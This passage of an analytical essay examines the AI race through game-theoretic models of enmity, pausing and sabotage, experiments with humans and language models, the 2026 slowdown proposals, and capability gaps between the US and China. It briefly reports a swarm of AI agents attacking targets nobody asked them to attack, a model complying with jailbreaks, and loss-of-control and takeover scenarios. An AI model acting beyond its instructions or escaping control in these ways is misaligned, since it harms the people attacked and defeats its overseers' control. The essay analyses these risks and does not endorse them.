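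Emery and his co-authors find that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most of the conditions they study, and that decisiveness makes enmity more harmful. The effect of information also depends on decisiveness. In the original model with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the risk is zero if no team knows any capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if every team knows both. That result seems to favor secrecy between rivals, but in one of Emery's examples, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m, which measures decisiveness, is above about 6. In less decisive races, openness mainly lets teams find out that they are far apart in capability, and they then compete less hard.

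They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's systems are dangerous too, each team has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions only partly protect it. The risk rises as the loser's precautions matter more, partly because the loser is often a weaker team that has cut corners.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how the number of competing companies affects safety. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of those resources go to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, yet they still race. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that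 quits would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by others, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

The same model weakens the claim that rivals will build at full speed whatever anyone else does. In the model, if one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can be better off. A firm that can quietly change its plans may not get this response. Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout is a reason to doubt such commitments between governments, since each would find it hard to check what the other was doing.

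A company may race for reasons other than the value it places on a competitor's success. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentives to race into the discounting of future benefits, the danger each company imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Only the contest corresponds closely to enmity, so making companies friendlier would leave the other two incentives in place.

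### How to estimate enmity

Enmity need not involve hostility. If W is the value of one's own safe success, L is the value of a rival's safe success and D is the value of a disaster, then

e = (W − L)/(W − D).

Suppose a government rates its own success at 100, a rival's at 40 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 0.6. If it comes to believe a disaster would mean human extinction, and rates that at −900, its enmity falls to 0.06 even though its view of the rival hasn't changed. People who expect AI to be able to kill everyone should therefore have low enmity, unless they consider life under the rival's dominance nearly as bad as extinction.

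Much of the disagreement about the United States and China is over how likely a safe Chinese success is to end in domination. Suppose an American official considers domination as bad as a disaster and values any other safe Chinese success at 0.8. The table shows the official's enmity at different chances of domination, and the resulting risk in the 2013 model if both countries have the same enmity and µ is 1.

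| Chance of domination | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | 0% | 25% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 17% | 48% |
| 90% | 0.92 | 46% | 64% |

In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. He says that Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. He adds that even if Chinese projects avoided those risks, they would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies".

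Only the fear of domination is a reason for high enmity, because enmity concerns a rival's *safe* success. The fear of carelessness can justify racing without any fixed-pie assumption. In the numerical example above, a country that didn't care who won would do better by racing if its rival had less than a 55 percent chance of avoiding disaster. But it would do even better if it could make the rival safer, for instance by sharing safety research.

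Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI labs published any safety evaluations in 2025. A US government center also found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when tested with a common jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American reference models. These figures show weaker protection against misuse, but they provide little evidence about whether a Chinese lab would lose control of a more advanced system.

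The evidence for domination is more speculative. Anthropic argues that China's government already uses AI for censorship and hacking, and that it could deploy new military capabilities within weeks. Bauschard agrees that the United States needs competitive defenses but replies that a better model cannot produce drones without minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains. A country's advantage must also be large and durable enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures. Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that the contest with China is not really a race and is not worth running.

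In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) gives a more specific reason to think that the United States could survive losing the research lead. He estimates that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run roughly nine times as many AI workers, including ones that defend against cyberattacks. On this view, a Chinese model that caught up with American ones would harm the United States much less than advocates of racing suppose. The estimate supports low American enmity only while the compute advantage lasts, and it gives China no comparable reassurance about an American lead.

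What each side says about the race can also increase enmity. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) argues that when American companies tell Washington that the loser will be permanently subjugated, Chinese leaders hear the same message and conclude that they must catch up or stop American development. Each side treated Amodei's September 2026 proposal as a gain for the other. Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.

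Between companies, enmity depends on whose interests count. If success would be worth $100 billion to a company, a competitor's success would leave it with $5 billion, and a disaster would leave it with nothing, its enmity is 0.95. An employee who would benefit from new medicines whichever company developed them, and who would die in a disaster, might have an enmity close to zero. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, another researcher, supported his warning and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

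Commercial stakes are a reason to expect companies to behave as if enmity were high. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to the proposal, but that doesn't show that the companies value one another's success. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that firms may support common rules simply because they relieve the pressure to keep up. A company that slowed down alone, weakening its competitive position, would provide better evidence of low enmity.

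## How a shared risk of catastrophe changes the race

A loss of control would harm both sides, so even a side that places no value on its rival's success can have a reason to hold back. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the disaster is, how bad it would be compared with winning, and how confident each side is that the other will hold back too.

### When racing stops being the better choice

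*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* works this out for two equally matched sides that each decide whether to build superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth W, and losing to a safe rival costs the same amount. The side that builds first has a probability q of losing control, which costs both sides D. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the gains and losses from the contest cancel on average and only the danger remains. One side's expected payoffs are:

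| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| Race | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

If the rival races, racing is better. The chance of disaster is q either way, and a side that pauses also gives up its chance of winning. If the rival pauses, racing is better only when (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means that q is below

q* = W/(W + D).

Below q* the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W), q* is 10 percent.

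The essay partly replies to Hunter Ash, a commentator who argued that a country can build a nuclear bomb without firing it, but that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. In the formula, q* reaches 50 percent only when D = W, which would make human extinction no worse than losing the race. The essay also notes that scientists feared the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the chance was small. If it had been large enough, the race to build the bomb would have been a stag hunt too.

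Apart from the disaster, this contest is a fixed pie, since one side wins what the other loses. An expanding pie can make racing more attractive. Suppose D is still 9W but the losing side loses only half of W, because it also benefits from the winner's technology. Both sides then prefer a race to a mutual pause when q is below about 2.7 percent.

The result depends on what decision-makers include in W. A commenter on the essay notes that a person in power might expect superintelligence to let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. If that prospect doubled W while D stayed the same, q* would rise from 10 to 18 percent. The essay's author adds that if the loser's system could also cause a disaster, each side could have a reason to pause even while the other raced, because a second project would add to the danger.

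### Why the fear of losing still matters

The cost of losing doesn't appear in the formula for q*, so the essay concludes that this fear never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. It does affect how much the two sides must trust each other. Pausing gains a side qD − (1 − q)W if the rival also pauses, and costs it (1 − q)W if the rival races. A side should therefore pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above

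(1 − q)W/(qD).

The table gives this chance when D = 9W, along with the chance a side would need if losing cost three times as much.

| Probability of disaster (q) | Confidence needed if losing costs W | Confidence needed if losing costs 3W |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 90% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% |
| 18% | 51% | 67% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% |

When the required confidence is below 50 percent, pausing is the less risky equilibrium, meaning the better choice for a side that has no idea what its rival will do. With D = 9W and a loss of W, this happens only when q is above 2/11, or about 18 percent. When q is between 10 and 18 percent, both sides prefer a joint pause, but a side with no information about its rival should race. If the loss is 3W, that range extends to 25 percent. A government that expects to be subjugated if it loses therefore needs better evidence that its rival will pause, even when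 it agrees that a joint pause would be best.

### A race in which companies can change speed

Real developers can change speed and respond to what they see their competitors do, rather than choosing once between racing and pausing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two companies that can do both. Each company's capability grows at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed, also between 0 and 1. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, can happen only while the more capable company is above the threshold.

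Until then, company i earns profits at the rate exp(aA_i − bA_j), where j is its rival and a is greater than b. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate b. If the two advance together, both companies' profits grow at rate a − b, so the market is an expanding pie.

At the threshold, the companies can race at speed 1 or pace themselves at speed g. Which of these is stable depends on λ, the rate of disaster from racing, averaged to account for risk that grows as the race goes on.

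| Disaster rate | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing |
| λ between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)a | Pacing |

Profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b) when both companies race than when both pace. If λ is below this difference, both companies expect to earn more by racing, even after allowing for disaster. If λ is above (1 − g)a, a company in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

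In the middle range, both companies would earn more by pacing, but they may still race. In one example, a company with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, compared with 0.3448 if it never slows down. The middle range has width (1 − g)b, so it exists only because one company's progress harms the other. If b were zero, the companies would race only when racing was better for both.

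Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company that stays on the threshold gives up less growth. If a is 2 and b is 1, pacing becomes possible at a disaster rate of 0.5 when g is 0.5, and at 0.1 when g is 0.9. Safety research has the opposite effect in the simpler model above, where lowering q from 15 to 5 percent turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma if D = 9W. The models differ in whom the research protects. A technique that makes hastily built systems less dangerous benefits developers who race, while a better way to tell when a system is ready mostly helps those willing to wait for the result.

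Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that keep new systems secret until they deploy them. Secrecy lets a company race and build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing can continue only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Suppose a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the discount rate is 3, and the disaster rate is constant above the threshold. If a racing company gains one unit of capability per year, the longest secrecy that still permits pacing is about one month when λ is 0.6 and seven months when λ is 0.9. The time units are only illustrative, but the example shows that a greater shared danger can make up for poorer monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff of the testing organization METR, could shorten the period of secrecy.

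### Countries that can pause or sabotage

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two countries that may differ in capability. If a country races and wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A country that pauses creates no such risk and can still win, though less often, so a pause does not end the contest. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C. After a safe win, the loser's payoff depends on the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.

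If its rival pauses, a country should pause too when C is at least

(winner's advantage ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^−B) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1.

The rival's chance of winning is its chance when both countries race or both pause. B measures how much racing helps a country overtake a paused rival. It equals 0.15 divided by the uncertainty about the technology, so racing helps most when uncertainty is low and small differences in capability decide the outcome. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a country would pause even if its rival races.

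Roussel and colleagues identify four "worlds", each with different stable outcomes. The table gives the values of C that produce each world when the winner's advantage is 1 and uncertainty is 0.1.

| World | Stable outcome | Equal countries | Leader has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.0 |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | C from 1.0 to 3.7 |
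| Trust | Both race or both pause | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.7 |

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, C is 4. Equal countries are then in the Trust world, which matches the stag hunt in the simpler model at a 15 percent risk. But each country needs only about 31 percent confidence that its rival will pause, compared with 63 percent in the simpler model, because a country that pauses alone still has an 18 percent chance of winning. An agreement that lets each side keep the ability to resume quickly may therefore require less trust than one under which a cheated side loses for good.

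A country with a large lead does not need to trust its rival in order to pause. At a C of 2, a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning would pause whatever its rival did. The laggard would still race, because a paused leader gives it its best chance of overtaking, so persuading the leading country of the danger would not be enough to stop the race.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters from researchers, polls, and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. They also cite the safety institutes that several governments then founded. These are evidence of concern, but a government can fund a safety institute without believing that a catastrophe would outweigh the benefits of winning the race. In September 2026, Trump rejected a slowdown, which is evidence against their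 claim. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, Root (2026) gives the United States and China the more hostile option of sabotaging each other's work. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in the basic game both countries choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems.

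Repeated play therefore doesn't guarantee restraint. It helps the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model because if one speeds up, the other can do the same, and both would lose from the resulting race. It helps much less if the likely response is an attack that leaves one side unable to retaliate.

Whether sabotage is a realistic option is disputed. Some strategists believe the threat of it could keep the peace, because any country that made a bid for dominance would expect its rivals to disable its AI projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. If so, Root's basic game overstates how much damage sabotage would do, but the threat also can't be relied on to hold back a country that wants to race.

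### What people did in an experimental race

These models assume that players respond to the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tested how people behave in a simplified race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the study. Pairs of players acted as rival companies and chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step per round, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A player who chose unsafe development against a safe rival earned 2.4 that round, and the rival earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The winner received a prize of 100, worth £2.

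Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was p multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. The researchers set p at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different groups.

Mutual safety has a higher expected payoff than mutual risk-taking once p exceeds about 13 percent, but that doesn't make it stable. Against a rival who is always safe, a player expects 59 from always being safe and 121.6(1 − p) from always being unsafe, so being unsafe is better until p reaches about 51 percent. If players could choose only between these two strategies, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 13 and 51 percent and a stag hunt when p is between 51 and 92 percent. The groups with a maximum risk of 60 and 90 percent were both in the stag hunt range.

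Players still took many risks. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the latter two groups and found no difference between them. People's willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured before the race, didn't predict their choices.

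The 10 percent group is harder to compare with the others because the researchers added it after seeing how the first players behaved, and 67 of its 97 members were from South Africa, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 percent group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences in risk between the groups no longer predicted players' choices from the second round on.

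A rival's behavior mattered more. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. The evidence for the effect in the study's title is weaker. Players who fell behind took more risks after rounds in which both players chose safety, but this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) when the researchers accounted for players' first choices, and not significant when they did not (p = 0.113). The researchers had not originally planned either analysis, so new experiments need to confirm both findings.

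The experiment also didn't include a shared catastrophe. A reckless winner could lose its own earnings, but the loser always kept what it had earned in each round. If either player's recklessness could ruin both, people might be more careful, or they might be less careful because their own caution would protect them only partly.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe choices varied widely:

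| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

People also differed from one another much more than repeated runs of the same model did. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but a rival's previous move, the best predictor of people's choices, did little to predict the model's.

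It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this closely in only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't among those they compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time. The researchers also told some models how willing to act to take risks, and switching from the most cautious instruction to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Such simulations are poor evidence of how governments would behave because the results depend so much on how the researcher describes the players.

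### The proposals of 2026

In 2026, people inside AI companies began asking for a coordinated slowdown. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei followed in September with a plan for the industry and gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

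Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law restricts such cooperation. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Musk in supporting the idea.

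*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, added principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and pacing itself. Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems. This is a fair criticism of models in which q is a constant and the only choices are to race or to pause. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third choice, in which a country keeps developing AI but puts more effort into safety, which they expect would be rational in some circumstances.

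The United States and China have taken smaller steps. Besides their November agreement on military decisions, Trump and Xi have agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, CBS News reported. Neither measure limits how fast either country develops superintelligence. If the race is a stag hunt, the channel could help the two sides settle on a joint pause, provided each has some reason to believe the other.

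### Verification, disagreement and the interests of the leaders

A promise alone gives a country little reason to believe that its rival will pause. A country that secretly intends to race also benefits if its rival pauses, since its expected payoff rises from −qD to (1 − q)W − qD. It would therefore make the same promise as a country that intends to pause. This is why the essay calls verification and assurance the hard part of an agreement.

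Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is racing in secret. If inspectors who would detect four in five secret projects find nothing, the chance that the rival is pausing rises from 50 to 83 percent. With D = 9W, a loss of W and a 15 percent chance of disaster, the government needs only 63 percent. Evaluators inside American companies could provide this kind of evidence to other American companies, and to China if it trusted them. But they would tell Washington nothing about Chinese projects, and Amodei accepts that compliance by authoritarian governments would be difficult to verify.

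The two sides may also disagree about the danger. Suppose both consider a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent. Only the first is in a stag hunt. The second will race whatever its rival does, and if the first knows this, it will race as well. The less worried side therefore determines whether both race, unless the other can offer it something in return for holding back.

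Rivals could disagree about the risk of catastrophe, as experts do. According to Roussel and colleagues, median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent, while between 38 and 51 percent of researchers in a survey of more than 2,700 saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad. Amodei and Musk have given figures of 10 percent or more, but Altman has said only that the chance is "not zero". Someone who put it at 2 percent would prefer a mutual pause to racing alone only if a disaster were more than 49 times as bad as winning is good. A side that is more worried therefore has a reason to share evidence about accidents and failed safety tests with its rival, even if it would share nothing else.

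A pause can also favor whoever is ahead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would preserve both the companies' commercial advantage and the American lead. Suppose a pause locked in an advantage worth half of W to the leader and an equal loss for the laggard. With D = 9W, the leader would prefer the pause to racing alone if the chance of disaster exceeded 5 percent, but the laggard would prefer it only if the chance exceeded 15 percent. Chinese officials could therefore share Amodei's estimate of the risk and still reject his terms.

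A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially if a company that is winning leads the effort. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. A company can benefit from a slowdown even if the danger is real. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, pacing is stable because both companies earn more by doing it. But their model leaves out newcomers and customers, who might lose from an agreement between two dominant firms. When one company is ahead in the model, it has to wait at the safety threshold while the other catches up, a sacrifice that Amodei's plan avoids. A common safety limit that lets followers close the gap would protect the leaders less than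 a rule that slows every company equally.

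## Whether the first to build advanced AI takes everything

Falling behind in AI matters less to a country that can catch up later. The argument for racing assumes it can't, because the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014 as enough for complete world domination. If such a lead is possible, AI could make the world a thousand times richer and still be a fixed prize, because one side would decide who got the wealth. If it isn't, losing is much less frightening because, as Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI*, the other countries could resist the winner together and might catch up in time.

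A lead in AI could become lasting dominance through faster AI research, military force, economic growth or control of a market. In each case, the leader has to achieve that dominance before others catch up.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many tests of AI models into one index, found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was about as capable as one OpenAI had released the previous December.

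GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Developers of closed models keep them on their own servers and sell access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the two kinds on tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
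| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese) and the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | June 2026 | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber | June 2026 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
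| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, cyber | 2026 | 4 to 7 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On problems from a high school mathematics tournament, GLM-5.2 scored 98 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99 percent. On a software test that CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train on the answers, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80 percent.

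Estimates also moved in both directions during 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that China's performance gap with the US shrank from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. But Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that by December 8, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had no Chinese model in its top ten. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been 4 points in January, but the firm has since changed its index to give more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks, so the figures aren't comparable. More tellingly, the gap grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the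 best Chinese score by 1.

The leading company also changes. OpenAI had the highest score in Epoch AI's index until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November 2025, and Anthropic now leads Artificial Analysis's ranking. Chinese companies have done well on narrower rankings. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 outranked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed well below the newest leading models on hacking tasks.

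### AI that speeds up its own improvement

A lead of several months could become decisive if AI systems took over AI research. Better systems would then produce their successors faster, in a feedback loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion.

Suppose a rival is always seven months behind the leader. If each new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, the leader is never more than one generation ahead. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader finishes its fifth generation soon after month 23, when the rival has finished only its first. If each generation instead takes longer than the last because the remaining problems are harder, the seven-month delay matters less and less.

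Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step would be decisive. A system at capability level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. To get that far ahead, a developer would have to overcome some lasting advantages that followers have. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so improving on the best systems may be harder than catching up with them. Followers can also train their own models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. Better algorithms might avoid these diminishing returns, but nobody knows for how long.

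Theft could close the gap even faster. Security specialists rate AI companies' security on a five-level scale, where level 5 means a company could stop a determined operation by a powerful state. *Against racing to AGI* puts the companies at level 2 or 3 and considers a quick move to level 4 or 5 very unlikely. A country that stole a finished model would still need the skill and chips to use it.

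An intelligence explosion would also make it harder for anyone to keep control of the leading system. A developer that lost control of a dominant AI it had built would not become dominant itself.

The best reply, from a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, is that once AI systems do all the research, no human employee will know the important secrets and no human spy will be able to get a job near them. A company could stop its AI systems from leaking more easily than it could stop an entire industry of people, and its superior AI would also protect it from hackers. Even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, could then outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

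This reply is convincing about a late stage of automation but less so about the period before it. A rival that stole a model just before research became fully automatic could begin its own intelligence explosion from nearly the same point. The leader would also have to stop selling access to its best systems, because rivals could learn from those systems' answers.

Some evidence suggests that the loop has begun. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads has risen from less than 1 percent to 26 percent, Huxiu reported, and OpenAI's researchers now use AI agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per person per day, up from 0.5. These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research has become. If AI were doing extra experiments of little value, both figures could rise without much effect on progress.

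The gaps measured since 2023 can't settle the question, because people did most of the research during those years. If AI made only the leader's research ten times as fast, the leader would make almost six years of progress at the old pace during a seven-month lead. If AI sped up both sides tenfold, a rival that had been seven months behind would be only about three weeks behind. Public comparisons also leave out the unreleased systems that companies use internally, which are the ones that would drive an intelligence explosion.

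### A military breakthrough

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that AI would give one country a decisive military advantage only if it improved that country's forces suddenly and also overcame its rivals' nuclear weapons. If the country's military power grew gradually, others could keep up or intervene before it became unbeatable. It also could not safely coerce rivals that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

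AI might weaken nuclear deterrence by locating submarines and mobile missiles, or by disabling the systems that leaders use to order a launch. But an attacker would need almost complete success. If a rival has 100 warheads and an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 37 percent. The attacker could try to intercept any that survive, but it would have to build the defenses first.

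Manufacturing is another obstacle, as Bauschard argued about drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Robots could eventually speed up production, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that they succeeded at 89.4 percent of manipulation tasks in one software simulation and only 12 percent of real household tasks. These results will soon be outdated, but they show why a lead in software may not bring a lead in production.

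A lead in AI models can become a military advantage fastest in cyberattacks, because these don't need new factories. On a test of how far models could get in exploiting flaws in the software behind Chrome, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. A country with the better model might find weaknesses that its rival missed. But *Against racing to AGI* notes that even states with leading cyber capabilities have carried out few very damaging attacks during wars. That record predates the latest models, so it is weak evidence about what those models could do. Still, China and Russia retain their nuclear deterrents, and the American lead in models has not given the United States decisive military superiority.

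### Growth that outpaces everyone else

A country might also dominate the world without attacking anyone. The researcher Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative. Countries growing at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. But after AGI, growth might accelerate, because a country could use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce still more output. The larger economy would then grow faster than smaller ones. Most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth that much.

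Davidson uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant. A country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output. The table applies the equation to two countries that don't trade or share technology. Country A starts with 60 percent of their combined output and grows by 3 percent a year at first.

| Year | Output of A | Output of B | A's share | A's annual growth rate |
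|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% |

Country B's output nearly triples but still becomes insignificant compared with Country A's. The equation would make A's output infinite soon after year 33, so physical limits must slow growth at some point.

A country or alliance needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world, because the other countries would act as a single economy if they traded freely with one another. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so that combined economy would be three times its size and would outgrow it. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. The United States might reach that share alone, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio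 of American to foreign output rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce 73 percent of the total.

No country makes everything it needs, and semiconductor production in particular depends on suppliers in many countries. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept the losses from ending trade. If every country's output fell by two-thirds, the leader would keep the same share of world output, and an economy that doubled every few weeks would soon recover.

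Davidson finds imitation harder to dismiss as an obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world. Followers can copy technologies without repeating the research, as Japan and China did when they caught up with richer countries in the twentieth century. The leader's own businesses would help them. An American AI company could earn a great deal by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, but those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that made Americans richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. A group that had seized power might make that effort, as might an alliance that extended today's controls on chip exports.

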